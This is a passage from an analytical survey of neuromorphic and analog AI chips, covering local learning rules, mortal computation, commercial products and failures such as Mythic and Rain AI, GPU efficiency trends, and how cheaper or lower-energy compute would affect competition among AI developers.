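Some methods give up on carrying errors backward at all. The best known in neuromorphic engineering is spike-timing-dependent plasticity, which imitates connections between nerve cells. If an input spike arrives shortly before the receiving neuron fires, the connection grows stronger, and if it arrives shortly after, the connection weakens. The change has a size of roughly

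a · e^(−|Δt|/τ)

where Δt is the time between the spikes, *a* is the largest possible change and τ is typically some tens of milliseconds. A chip can apply this rule with very little communication. But the rule only detects which spikes tend to occur together, so it doesn't tell an early layer how to change in order to reduce the network's final error. None of the language models that ran on Loihi 2 or NorthPole learned this way.

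Newer local rules give each layer its own objective. In Hinton's 2022 forward-forward algorithm, a layer learns to respond strongly to correct examples, such as a picture with the right label, and weakly to incorrect ones. Renaudineau and colleagues trained two-layer networks on the bear photographs with two variants of this method. The networks scored 89.5% and 89.6%, compared with 90.0% for backpropagation on the same cells, and the differences were well within the variation between runs.

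To change a weight, the team applied a single weak pulse and didn't check the result. Each weight is the difference between the values of two cells, so the chip can raise it by weakening the negative cell and lower it by weakening the positive one. The team calculated that these pulses used 460 times less energy than the conventional method, which checks each write, and that training used only 46% more energy than inference alone. The networks kept their accuracy for at least a month.

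However, a conventional network running in software had already turned each photograph into 32 numbers, which is the hardest part of recognizing a bear. The memristors held the weights, but a computer did the multiplications for the two-layer networks. The experiments used at most 8,064 cells, enough for about 4,000 weights.

Dupuis and colleagues, from the same group, later extended the approach to the layers that detect shapes. Their rule rewards a layer for responses that vary across the image, such as those at edges, but not for a uniformly strong response. They tested it on CIFAR-10 and on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. For SVHN, their simulation replayed the measured behavior of more than 2,400 real cells.

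| Test | Backpropagation | Local rule |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, exact updates | 86.3% | 83.7% |
| CIFAR-10, updates with the right direction but a fixed size | 60.7% | 83.3% |
| SVHN, simulated phase-change cells | 82.2% | 82.5% |
| SVHN, simulated resistive cells | 31.5% | 84.9% |

On phase-change cells, the local rule also needed only 6.4 pulses per cell, compared with 378 for backpropagation. This is strong evidence that a learning rule designed for cells with defects can compensate for them. However, the comparison puts backpropagation at a disadvantage, because it used the same crude pulses without the corrections that Tiki-Taka provides.

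The rule also depends on the spatial layout of images. Dupuis and colleagues found no systematic advantage in networks whose neighbouring units have no spatial relationship. The large matrices in language models also lack this relationship, so the result probably won't carry over to them without a new idea.

Local rules can also work outside electronics. The ETH Board's *Training algorithm breaks barriers to deep physical neural networks* reports that researchers at EPFL, a Swiss university, used a single algorithm to train systems based on sound, light and microwaves.

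### Mortal computation

If a network learns on one imperfect analog chip, its weights compensate for that chip's particular defects. The trained model may be useless on another chip, and it is lost when its own chip fails. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, calls this "mortal computation". A digital model can survive the loss of its machine because any suitable digital computer can run the same weights and get the same answers.

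In return, engineers no longer need identical chips, carefully checked weights or signals strong enough to overcome every irregularity. Wright and colleagues, who propose the fixed glass networks described earlier, quote Hinton's view that mortal computation "may be the only option" for running a trillion-weight network on a few watts. Mortal computation would require a learning procedure that works without exact knowledge of the hardware, which is why Hinton became interested in forward-forward training.

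In lectures since 2023, Hinton has also explained that such a model couldn't share what it learns as efficiently as a digital model can. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each train on different data, calculate how their weights should change and average the results, so that every copy benefits from what the others learned. With a trillion weights, each exchange can involve a trillion numbers. People can't share knowledge this way because their brains are all different, so they have to use language, and a sentence conveys perhaps a hundred bits. A collection of mortal chips would have the same handicap. Hinton concludes that digital intelligence may be the better kind despite its energy use.

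Hinton suggests distillation as one answer. A new chip learns to imitate the outputs of an old one, which are more informative than ordinary text because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. A single token chosen from 100,000 conveys at most 17 bits, while the probabilities also show which alternatives were nearly right. But every chip would need its own training, whereas a digital model can be copied to a million devices with almost no computation. If training each chip took 1% of the original computation, preparing a hundred chips would take as much computation as training the first model.

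Calibration is a simpler solution, and today's crossbars already rely on it. HERMES and IBM's speech chips run weights trained in software with only a modest loss of accuracy, because engineers check each cell as they write it. Checking takes more energy than writing with a single unchecked pulse, but this hardly matters if the chip writes its weights once and uses them for years. These analog chips are not "mortal" in Hinton's sense, because their weights can be copied from software to another chip.

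Designers could also combine shared weights with a small correction for each device. Wright and colleagues suggest making a small fraction of an otherwise fixed device adjustable, and possibly tuning that part with forward passes alone. If manufacturing were uniform enough, one correction would work for every copy. The small matrices that Li and colleagues train could correct each chip in a similar way, while more than 99% of the weights stay the same across chips. Nobody has shown that large numbers of analog chips can pool what they learn in this way.

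Hinton's argument therefore applies only weakly to crossbars with carefully written weights, and not at all to digital neuromorphic chips such as Loihi 2 and NorthPole, which can copy weights exactly. It is a serious problem for machines that save energy by tolerating large differences between copies, including some of the designs with the highest projected savings.

### The continuing need for GPU clusters

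Momeni, Rahmani and colleagues concluded in the 2024 preprint of their *Nature* review that no training method for physical networks had matched the scale and performance of backpropagation. Experiments in 2025 and 2026 have produced better learning rules and more stable cells, but they haven't changed that conclusion. A company with an excellent low-energy inference chip would still need either a large GPU cluster to train a leading model or a model that someone else had trained.

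Inference chips could do part of the work of training. In reinforcement learning, a model generates many answers, and the developer's software rewards the good ones and adjusts the weights. Generating the answers is inference, and it can take up much of the computation. GPUs would still calculate the adjustments, and the inference chip would need the new weights after each round. NorthPole can load them into ordinary rewritable memory, but a phase-change crossbar would have to reprogram its cells, which is slow and wears them out, and a chip with weights fixed in metal couldn't be updated at all.

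## What has reached the market

Customers can buy neuromorphic and analog chips today, but mainly for small devices that listen, watch or monitor machinery. No company sells one that runs a leading language model. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* cites an estimate by Yole Group, a market research firm, that neuromorphic sensing and computing earned $28 million worldwide in 2024. The five largest technology companies spent about 14,000 times as much on data centers in 2025. Yole forecasts $822 million by 2029, which would require sales to nearly double every year.

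### Products and their uses

The table lists the main chips and systems on sale or available to early customers. Most of the power figures come from the makers.

| Product | How it computes | Power | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| POLYN voice detector | Analog, with weights fixed in the circuit | About 34 microwatts | Detecting speech |
| Innatera Pulsar | Spiking, partly analog | 0.4 to 0.6 milliwatts in typical tasks | Sound and radar sensors |
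| SynSense Speck | Digital spiking, with an event camera on the chip | From about 0.7 milliwatts | Detecting gestures and movement |
| BrainChip AKD1500 | Digital, event-driven | Under 300 milliwatts | Keywords, objects, machine faults |
| Mythic M1076 | Analog flash crossbars | About 4 watts | Analysing video |
| EnCharge EN100 | Analog in-memory | About 8 watts (laptop version) | AI on personal computers |
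| Sparxity JUBIS | Digital, event-driven | About 3 kilowatts for the chips alone | Research |

The smallest chips do jobs for which a GPU would use too much power. A coin battery holding 0.7 watt-hours could run POLYN's detector for more than two years, and the device's main processor could sleep until someone speaks. Innatera makes a similar case for its microcontrollers (small processors that handle sensor data) in Electronic Design's *Is Neuromorphic Computing the Way for AI?* (2026).

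BrainChip, an Australian-listed company, sells its Akida chips and licenses the design to other chipmakers. *Heterogeneous Computing in Space* (Tapson, 2026) presents the company's case for using its chips on spacecraft, where power, weight and radio links to Earth are all limited. According to *BrainChip links Akida processors with IBM Symphony* (Lagonsin, 2026), new software lets an IBM scheduling program send light inference tasks to Akida instead of a GPU. BrainChip's *Sequora IP* advertises a newer design for running generative AI on a device without a network connection. Sales have been tiny so far. In 2024, BrainChip had revenue of about $0.4 million and lost about $24 million.

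TechTarget finds no compelling high-volume application in which neuromorphic chips beat the alternatives, but it cites a 2025 test in which one used 99.5% less energy and took 77% less time than Nvidia's GTX 1080, a graphics card from 2016. These figures match excerpts from a student degree project on the Akida chip by Carl Chemnitz and Malik Ermis, posted in *BRN Discussion Ongoing*, a thread on an investors' forum. The 77% reduction in time was for recognizing handwritten digits. On a larger network that detects objects, Akida still used at least 96% less energy but was slower, taking 161 milliseconds compared with 74 for the GTX 1080.

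EnCharge grew out of research by Naveen Verma at Princeton University. Princeton Engineering's *The next AI frontier?* reports that Verma's analog in-memory chip is ten times as energy-efficient as the best current chips, and reports $18.2 million in funding from DARPA, the US military's research agency. EnCharge raised more than $100 million in February 2025 and announced the EN100 that May. The EN100 keeps large models in ordinary external memory, which its bigger version reads at 272 gigabytes per second. A model with 8 billion 4-bit weights fills 4 gigabytes, so that version can generate at most 68 tokens per second for one user, however efficient its analog arithmetic is.

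### Research systems and the missing Loihi 3

Sparxity, called SpiNNcloud until October 2026, sells racks of SpiNNaker2 chips. *Sparxity brings sparse computing to Jülich* (Peddie, 2026) reports that the company has installed a system with 656,640 cores at a German supercomputing center. At 152 cores per chip, that is 4,320 chips. Researchers can use the system for calculations with many zeros, such as some optimization problems. *Sparxity sells brain-inspired sparse AI systems* (Peddie, 2026) gives the company's own totals as 70,000 chips built, 12 racks deployed, 30 customers and $90 million in funding. Most of the demand probably still comes from research institutions, but Sparxity now wants to expand into AI inference.

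According to *Neuromorphic Computing* (2025), Intel doesn't sell its Loihi 2 chip to the public. It provides access through a research community that qualified groups can join for free. Intel's Hala Point system, which the company says draws up to 2,600 watts, is also a research machine.

Several websites nevertheless describe a third generation of Intel's Loihi chip as a finished product. TokenRing's *The Brain-Like Revolution* (2026) says Loihi 3 was released in January 2026 with 8 million neurons and a 4-nanometre process. *The Brain‑Inspired Disruption Reshaping Edge AI* (2025) says the third-generation chip came out in April 2025 and compares it with a "2023 model". Intel had no new model in 2023; it announced Loihi 2 in September 2021.

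Intel has probably worked on a Loihi 3 chip, but there is no good evidence that it has released one. In September 2026, Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* listed Hala Point, the Loihi 2 chip and a board with eight of those chips, but not Loihi 3. It described commercial products as a goal for the coming years. Intel's press kit, *Neuromorphic Computing*, doesn't mention Loihi 3 either, but that omission is weak evidence because the kit also leaves out Hala Point. A poster on the BrainChip investors' forum recalled that Mike Davies, who leads Intel's neuromorphic research, had described Loihi 3 as still under development in mid-2025.

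Peddie (2026) reports in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs* that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new architecture, which may be neuromorphic.

### Mythic and Rain AI

Mythic was founded in 2012 to run neural networks in analog flash memory, and it announced its first product in 2020. By May 2021 it had raised about $165 million. It ran out of money in November 2022, and investors revived it the following March with $13 million. In December 2025 it raised another $125 million and promised chips up to 100 times as energy-efficient as GPUs.

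Mythic's M1076, the flash chip with 80 million weights in the earlier comparison of capacity, worked. It reached 25 TOPS on about 4 watts, or roughly 6 TOPS/W. In September 2022, Nvidia announced the Jetson Orin Nano, which peaks at 40 TOPS on 15 watts, or 2.7 TOPS/W, with sparsity and half that without. The M1076 was only two to five times as efficient on paper. To get that advantage, customers had to accept a chip that held only small networks and needed special software. The M1076 was also made on a 40-nanometre process, because manufacturers couldn't readily build this kind of flash memory into their newest chips.

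Timing also hurt Mythic. It took eight years to reach a product while digital chips kept improving, and venture capital became scarce in 2022. Investors might have continued if its technical lead had been larger, but its first customers made cameras and similar devices, a limited market for a company that had spent so much.

Rain AI never brought a product to market. Founded in 2017, it planned analog chips that could learn by equilibrium propagation. Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, invested personally, and in 2019 OpenAI signed a non-binding agreement to buy $51 million of Rain's chips once they were available. In 2022 Rain raised $25 million in a round led by Prosperity7, a fund owned by the Saudi oil company Aramco. The US government later made the fund sell its stake on national-security grounds.

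Rain meanwhile moved to a digital in-memory design, which gave up much of the original idea. By mid-2025, according to press reports, a planned $150 million funding round had collapsed and Rain was looking for a buyer. The forced sale probably hurt the company, but Rain had also gone eight years without a commercial chip. The change of design suggests that trainable analog hardware was much harder to build than the founders had expected.

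### Unconventional AI's $475 million

Unconventional AI, the company behind the Un-0 image generator, raised $475 million in its first funding round in December 2025, about 17 times Yole's estimate of the whole neuromorphic market in 2024. Nellis (2026), in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*, gives Unconventional AI's valuation as $4.5 billion. The company's founder, Naveen Rao, previously sold the chip startup Nervana to Intel for more than $400 million. Its backers include the venture firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia, and Amazon founder Jeff Bezos.

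When Un-0 came out in June 2026, it ran on simulated oscillators (Deutscher, 2026, *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*). In October, Rao told Reuters that Unconventional AI had developed a first test chip and had nearly finished a second. The original plan was three years of research and five years to a product, but Rao said AI tools had sped up the work. To prepare for production, the company is buying NeuReality, an Israeli chip startup, and taking on about 40 of its employees.

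Making a test chip within a year is quick progress, but Nellis reports no measurements from it, so the company's goal of a thousandfold energy saving is still not supported by any measurement. The chip may contain only a few oscillators, or circuits for checking that the manufacturing works.

### How fast GPUs improve

All these companies are competing against hardware that keeps improving. Patel and Singh note that the major chipmakers now release new accelerators roughly every year and that GPUs still bring in about 80% of accelerator revenue. Nvidia's newest system, Vera Rubin NVL72, was already running at four cloud companies in July 2026 (Mitchell, 2026, *NVIDIA ramps up Vera Rubin AI system for cloud giants*).

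The table shows the peak rates in Nvidia's specifications, without the gains from sparsity, divided by each GPU's maximum power. For Rubin, that maximum is the highest reported power, 2,300 watts.

| GPU | Year | 16-bit TOPS/W | 8-bit TOPS/W | 4-bit TOPS/W | Gigabytes read per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 0.42 | – | – | 3.0 |
| A100 | 2020 | 0.78 | 1.6 | – | 5.1 |
| H100 | 2022 | 1.4 | 2.8 | – | 4.8 |
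| B200 | 2024 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 9.0 | 8.0 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 1.7 | 7.6 | 15 | 9.6 |

At 8 bits, efficiency rose almost fivefold between the A100 and Rubin, or about 30% a year. That is close to the long-term trend cited by Ho and colleagues, a doubling every 2.7 years. At 16 bits, efficiency didn't improve between the B200 and Rubin. Nvidia has put its effort into smaller number formats, and for buyers who can use the smallest format available, efficiency has risen about 49% a year since 2017.

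Memory has improved much more slowly. The amount of data a GPU can read per joule rose threefold in nine years, or about 14% a year. This favors chips that keep their weights in place, at least for tasks with a single user.

Although these are peak figures, they show how quickly newer GPUs can reduce an existing chip's efficiency advantage. IBM's HERMES reached 9.76 TOPS/W in its fast mode, about 3.5 times the efficiency of an H100 at 8 bits but only 1.3 times that of Rubin. In its precise mode, HERMES is a third as efficient as Rubin.

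### The lead a newcomer needs

If GPUs improve by a factor of *g* each year and a new chip takes *T* years to reach production, then its lead over today's GPUs must be

L = m · g^T

where *m* is the advantage it should still have when it goes on sale. Customers are unlikely to change their software for a gain of 20%. The table assumes that they would do so for a threefold gain and that development takes five years. Its last row uses Dally's ten-year record, in which the speed of a GPU per watt rose about 430-fold.

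| Measure of GPU progress | Yearly factor | GPU gain in five years | Lead needed today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data read per joule | 1.14 | 1.9-fold | 6-fold |
| 8-bit arithmetic | 1.30 | 3.7-fold | 11-fold |
| Arithmetic in the smallest format | 1.49 | 7.4-fold | 22-fold |
| Dally's ten-year record | 1.83 | 21-fold | 62-fold |

The last row is probably too demanding for the next five years, because GPUs can't keep halving the precision of their numbers. A lead of 10 to 20 times is a more reasonable requirement for a chip whose main benefit is efficient arithmetic. Few of the measured advantages on language models are that large once the GPU runs good software and serves several users. A chip that can serve one user without reading weights from memory needs a smaller lead, and the earlier estimate for HERMES was about fifty-fold, provided the model fits on the chip.

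The required lead also grows with delays. Over the eight years that Mythic needed, a 30% yearly gain makes GPUs about eight times as efficient, so a newcomer's design would have to start out 24 times as efficient as current GPUs to be three times as efficient at launch. The chip also has to stay competitive after that. If its maker needs to sell the same design for three years, a threefold lead shrinks to about 1.4-fold by the end.

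AI could shorten chip development. *Redwood tests AI-designed silicon* (Peddie, 2026) describes an accelerator that an AI system designed in under two weeks, including its firmware and drivers. It runs on an FPGA, so it hasn't needed to be manufactured yet. If development took two years instead of five, the lead needed in 8-bit arithmetic would fall from 11-fold to 5-fold. But Nvidia can use the same tools, and they can't do much to shorten the months a factory takes to make each test chip or the years it can take to make a new memory material reliable.

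### One model fixed in silicon

Ordinary digital circuits already offer some of the savings that analog designers promise, if the buyer accepts a less flexible chip. The startup Taalas's HC1 chip, unveiled in February 2026, runs a single model, Llama 3.1 8B, with the weights built in at the factory. According to Wright and colleagues, it reportedly generates around 10,000 tokens per second for each user, roughly 10 times as fast as GPUs running the same model, and draws about a tenth of the power.

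The HC1's speed is plausible because the chip doesn't have to read its weights from external memory. A B200 does, and at 8 bits per weight the model fills 8 gigabytes, so a B200 reading 8 terabytes per second can't exceed 1,000 tokens per second for one user. The HC1's energy advantage over a GPU serving many users is probably smaller than the product of the two ratios.

The HC1 also holds far more weights than any analog chip. Each HC1 stores 8 billion, so storing a trillion would take 125 of them, compared with more than 10,000 of the largest programmable crossbar chips.

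Customers give up the ability to change the model. Llama 3.1 came out in July 2024, 19 months before the chip. Taalas says it can turn a new model into silicon in two months by changing only two layers of the chip. It also admits that compressing most of the weights to 3 bits made the model's answers somewhat worse. A fixed chip would better suit a company that runs one small model for a year or more, such as for translation or customer service, than one that needs the latest model every few months.

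The HC1 is a tough competitor for analog chips because it needs no new memory material, converters or correction for drift. An analog inference chip that can't easily be rewritten is inflexible in much the same way, so it has to save considerably more energy than a fixed digital chip to be worth the extra trouble.

### The software barrier

New hardware also needs software, and even chips that use ordinary digital circuits have failed for lack of it. Most researchers write their models in PyTorch, a free programming framework. A new model usually works at once on an Nvidia GPU, because Nvidia and its users have spent almost two decades writing fast routines for nearly every operation. The maker of a different chip has to write those routines itself, divide each model among the chip's cores and check that the answers are still accurate. It must repeat some of this work whenever researchers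 invent a new kind of layer.

Neuromorphic and analog chips often need a retrained or different network. Even NorthPole, which is fully digital, needed one. TechTarget reports that each neuromorphic platform has its own tools, none as mature or accessible as PyTorch. Intel released an open-source framework, Lava, alongside Loihi 2, partly to give the field common software, but it has not become a standard. Katti and colleagues name software, training and the fit with applications as the main bottlenecks for Loihi 2 and SpiNNaker2.

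Intel's record with conventional AI chips is the clearest evidence of how much software matters. It bought Nervana in 2016, then dropped Nervana's chips in 2020 in favour of the Gaudi line, which it had acquired for about $2 billion. In October 2024 its then chief executive said Gaudi would miss its $500 million sales target for the year, partly because its software was hard to use. A year later, SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Intel had effectively shelved Gaudi and planned to release new GPUs every year instead. Intel couldn't overcome the software barrier even with digital chips that do ordinary arithmetic, and a startup with an unfamiliar machine will find it harder.

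This barrier may be getting lower. AI systems now write much of the code that new chips require, and the Redwood project included the low-level routines for running its models. A company that serves one popular model to millions of people also needs far fewer routines than one that sells a general-purpose chip. Taalas is an extreme case, since its software only has to run one model. But even with AI tools, models still have to be retrained for noisy hardware, which takes a lot of computation.

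### Small markets or hard physics?

Supporters of neuromorphic and analog hardware can argue that its commercial failures are weak evidence against the technology. On this view, GPUs won because sales for video games, and later for AI, funded decades of improvement, while alternative chips had no comparable market. *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* argues similarly that commercial demand drove the progress of digital processors, and that neuromorphic engineers should therefore look for products that can fund progress in their own hardware.

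Commercial failure is not a reliable sign of bad physics, since digital challengers such as Nervana failed too. Sales volume also matters. If a sensor chip costs $50 million to develop and earns a profit of $1 per unit, its maker has to sell 50 million chips to recover the cost, whereas a data-center chip with the same development cost and a profit of $10,000 per unit has to sell only 5,000. The neuromorphic and analog chips that do sell are in sensors, the market where the energy measurements favor them most.

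The size of a market partly depends on what the hardware can do. Mythic sold to camera makers because its chip could hold only small networks. *In-Sensor-Memory Computing* puts fully analog designs of the kind it describes at readiness levels 4 to 5 on a nine-level scale, which means they work in a laboratory or a simulated setting but not yet in a product. It attributes this to two physical problems, drifting conductance and variation between memory cells. Furber (2023), in *Digital neuromorphic technology*, adds that digital neuromorphic chips behave more consistently than analog ones and can use the newest manufacturing processes. Revenue from more customers would fund work on the physical problems but wouldn't eliminate them.

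The boom in language models provides a partial test, because since late 2022 there has been an enormous market for any chip that runs large models faster or on less power. The challengers that have profited from it are digital. Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology in December 2025, in a deal reported at about $20 billion, and OpenAI agreed in January 2026 to buy more than $10 billion of computing from Cerebras. No one has placed a comparable order for analog or spiking chips. Groq and Cerebras had both built unusual chips and had to write their own software, but neither had to make a new kind of memory cell work.

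The test is incomplete because analog companies only recently raised large sums for this market. Mythic raised new money and Unconventional AI raised its first round in December 2025. On its original schedule, Unconventional AI would have a product around the end of 2030. If GPU efficiency improves by 30% a year, GPUs will by then do nearly four times as much 8-bit arithmetic per joule as in December 2025.

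## What cheaper computation would do to competition

Electricity makes up less than a tenth of the cost of training or serving a leading AI model, so a chip that only saved energy would do little to help smaller companies compete. Low-energy hardware would have a much larger effect if it were also cheaper to buy. It would also greatly help companies that can afford more chips but lack the power to run them.

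### Energy, chips and buildings

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates what developers spent on the largest models released up to the end of 2023. On average, 44% of the cost of the final training run went to AI chips, 29% to the rest of the servers, 17% to the network between them and 9% to energy. The hardware figures count only the value the hardware lost during the run, since its owner can use it again. For four models, including GPT-4, the paper also estimates the cost of staff and experiments. With these included, energy was only 2 to 6% of the total, hardware 47 to 64% and staff 29 to 49%.

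Cottier and colleagues left out the cost of the data center's buildings. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, includes it in a model of a typical American site with one gigawatt of Nvidia's GB200 systems. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, such a site costs $38 billion to build and equip and $0.9 billion a year to operate. The total is $8.5 billion a year when the initial cost is spread over the life of the buildings and equipment.

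In the model, the equipment runs at 71% of capacity, and cooling and other overheads add 14%. The site therefore uses about 7.1 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity a year, which cost $0.59 billion at 8.34 cents each. In the table, the share for servers is Epoch AI's figure, and the others are rough calculations from its inputs.

| Part of the cost | Billion dollars a year | Share |
|---|---|---|
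| Servers | 5.1 | 60% |
| Network equipment | 0.7 | 8% |
| Buildings, cooling and grid connection | 1.8 | 21% |
| Electricity | 0.6 | 7% |
| Maintenance, staff, taxes and the rest | 0.3 | 4% |

Electricity is an even smaller share of a whole company's expenses. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's 2025 expenses at $9.7 billion, including $6.8 billion for compute. If electricity made up 7% of the compute spending, it was about 5% of the company's expenses. Epoch's figures are approximate because they come from press reports of Anthropic's projections.

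If energy is a share *e* of the cost and new hardware uses *k* times less of it, the cost falls to

C = 1 − e + e/k

of its old level. With *e* = 0.1, a tenfold energy saving brings the cost down to 91% and a thousandfold saving brings it down to 90.01%. Even free electricity would save only 10%.

The formula slightly understates the savings, because a site that draws less power also needs fewer transformers and less cooling. The table shows how much the owner of Epoch AI's model data center would save on the same amount of computation if the whole cost of the buildings shrank in proportion to the power, which is a generous assumption.

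| What becomes cheaper | Saving with 10 times less energy | Saving with 1,000 times less energy |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 6% | 7% |
| Electricity and buildings | 25% | 28% |
| Electricity and buildings, with servers and network at half price | 59% | 62% |

The price of the chip matters far more than the size of the energy saving. If servers and network equipment cost 10% more than GPU systems that do the same work, the extra cost would cancel the entire electricity saving.

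Cutting memory might save more money than cutting electricity use. Epoch AI finds that high-bandwidth memory, the fast external memory that feeds a GPU, accounts for 63% of the component costs of AI chips. A chip that stored the weights in its own arrays would need much less of it. Memory is a smaller share of the price buyers pay, though, because that price includes the chipmaker's profit margin. Crossbars also use a lot of silicon. Even on the optimistic density estimate for IBM's flash arrays, a trillion-weight model would need about 19 times as many of these chips as H100s. Nobody has shown that the extra silicon would cost less than the memory it replaced.

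### A company short of power

A shortage of power changes this calculation. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had "a bunch of chips sitting in inventory that I can't plug in", according to TechRadar. Works in Progress attributes such delays mainly to grid connections. The median American power plant waited less than 20 months to connect in 2005, but the wait later rose to 55 months.

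If a site's power is fixed, its output depends on how much computation it gets from each joule. A tenfold improvement across the whole site would allow ten times the output. Replacing only the GPUs would achieve much less, because they use about 40% of the power in an AI data center, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. If everything else used as much energy per unit of output as before, output would rise by a factor of

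1 / (0.6 + 0.4/k)

which is 1.6 when *k* is 10 and can never exceed 1.7. Cooling would shrink along with the heat, so the real gain would be somewhat higher. But a new chip also needs efficient servers and networks around it to come close to a tenfold gain.

The owner would also have to buy the extra chips. ChinaTalk's *How Much AI Does $1 Get You in China vs America?* calculates that a 400-megawatt data center can power about 237,000 of Nvidia's H200 GPUs, in systems that cost more than $13.8 billion. If similar systems used a tenth of the power, the site could run 2.4 million GPUs, but at the same price per GPU, the systems would cost about $138 billion.

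*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) projects that the largest AI supercomputer of 2030 will cost $200 billion and draw 9 gigawatts. Hardware that used a tenth of the energy would cut the power to 0.9 gigawatts, which several existing sites could nearly supply. But most of the $200 billion cost would remain, and few companies could spend that much. The companies that a power shortage holds back today are largely those with the most money for chips, so they would gain the most if the shortage ended.

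The shortage may also be less severe than it looks. Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025) argues that the shortage will delay American data centers by months, not years. Gas turbines, solar panels and agreements to cut consumption at peak times could provide the roughly 100 gigawatts that AI might need by 2030. Companies can also afford expensive power, since tripling the price of electricity would raise the total cost in the model above by only 14%. If Epoch AI is right, low-energy hardware would let the richest companies expand a little sooner.

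The newsletter ruima describes the United States as short of power and China as short of efficient chips. An efficient chip that only the most advanced factories could make would therefore relieve the American shortage, while an efficient chip that China's own factories could make would relieve the Chinese shortage.

### A leader and a follower

The effects are larger if computation as a whole becomes cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, model what happens to rivals with different budgets. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buy f_h(i) operations. Its algorithms turn those operations into a model with performance

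p = f_a(f_h(i))

Better hardware and better algorithms each have two effects. The access effect lets more developers reach a given level of performance, and the performance effect lets each developer reach a higher level with the same budget. Pilz and colleagues illustrate the access effect with an image classifier that cost more than $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose a follower spends $1 million on training, which buys 1 unit of compute, and a leader spends $1 billion, which buys 1,000. If computation becomes ten times cheaper, the follower has 10 units and the leader has 10,000, so the ratio between them stays the same. But if writing usable computer code takes 5 units, the follower can now do something the leader has been able to do for years. If a harder task takes 5,000 units, the leader becomes the first to manage it.

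Cheaper computation may narrow the absolute gap in quality between a leader and a follower even if the ratio of their compute stays the same. Researchers have found that a model's prediction error falls roughly as a small power of its training compute. With an exponent of 0.05, chosen for illustration, a leader with about a thousand times the follower's compute would have an error of 1.00 to the follower's 1.41. Making computation ten times cheaper would lower these errors to 0.89 and 1.26, narrowing the gap from 0.41 to 0.37. Whether customers would notice the change depends on the task.

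Even without a hardware breakthrough, ordinary progress would let the follower reach the leader's present level. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation a dollar buys doubled about every two years, and S&P Global cites one that the compute needed for a given level of pretraining performance halved about every eight months. Together these amount to about two doublings a year. A thousandfold gap is about ten doublings, so at that rate the follower would need about five years to reach that level without increasing its budget.

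| Breakthrough | Fall in total cost | Time the follower saves |
|---|---|---|
| Computation ten times cheaper | 90% | 20 months |
| Ten times less energy, with cheaper buildings | 25% | 2.5 months |
| Ten times less energy, with nothing else cheaper | 6% | 2 to 3 weeks |

These savings apply to capabilities the leader already has. For anything neither company could do just after the breakthrough, the follower would still be five years behind. Pilz and colleagues stress that this delay matters for safety, because the largest developers will probably be the first to encounter dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help design biological weapons. Governments can use the delay to prepare defenses.

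Real companies differ from those in the simple model, which keep their budgets fixed and share all their methods. Three things widen the gap between the leaders and other companies. The leaders have raised their spending much faster than others have, and they publish less about their algorithms than they used to. Some of them, including Google and Amazon, also design their own chips, and Pilz and colleagues expect their internal teams to get lower prices and earlier access than outside customers.

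### How smaller rivals could catch up

Cheaper hardware could still erode the advantage of scale in applications where extra performance is no longer useful. For example, a voice-controlled appliance that recognizes a fixed set of commands doesn't benefit from understanding rare words. Pilz and colleagues call this limit a performance ceiling. Once the leader reaches it, falling hardware costs help followers catch up.

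Much commercial work may be near such a ceiling. In an interview with Nadella that The Next Web reported in 2026, the interviewer pointed out that most firms use AI for jobs like managing inventory and don't need it to solve Fermat's theorem. Such firms could run a free open-weight model. They wouldn't have to pay for training, so a cheap inference chip could be enough to make them independent of the largest AI companies.

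New hardware could also help newcomers if it came from factories that don't make GPUs. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argued in 2026 that compute is becoming scarcer and that the leaders will increasingly outbid companies with little revenue for it. Spot prices for renting GPUs had risen by more than 40% since February. A chip made on an older process would add to the supply without competing for the same production lines, and the extra supply could help small buyers more than the chip's low electricity costs.

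Small companies may catch up in quality without catching up in sales. Google has built its chatbot into its search engine and office software, so switching to an equally good rival is inconvenient for customers. In trading or litigation, where one side wins at the other's expense, even a slightly better model can be worth a great deal. Small companies would therefore gain most in uses where an adequate answer is enough and customers can easily switch suppliers.

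### When lower prices raise spending

The opposite view is that cheaper computation would strengthen the largest companies by increasing demand. Economists call it a rebound when increased use offsets an efficiency gain, and the Jevons paradox when total consumption rises. The outcome depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε. If the price falls to a fraction *c* of its old level, use is multiplied by c^(−ε) and total spending by c^(1−ε).

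| Fall in price | Elasticity | Use | Spending | Energy, if each operation uses a tenth as much |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.7 | 5.0 times | 0.5 times | 0.5 times |
| 90% | 1.3 | 20 times | 2.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 25% | 1.3 | 1.45 times | 1.1 times | 0.15 times |

Total energy use doubles in the second row because the price falls as far as the energy per operation does. If a low-energy chip cuts costs by only 25%, as in the last row, demand would need an implausibly high elasticity of 8 to cancel the energy saving. In a market short of power, however, companies would use any energy they saved, because they already want more computation than they can run.

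Spending has so far risen as computation has become cheaper. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that compute costs are falling fast but usage is growing even faster. *The hard physics and complex economics of AI's insatiable hunger for power* (Gillin, 2026) cites a Fitch estimate that the five largest cloud companies will spend $750 billion on data centers in 2026, up from more than $400 billion the year before. The same AI work can cost less even while GPU rents rise, because better software and newer models get more out of each chip.

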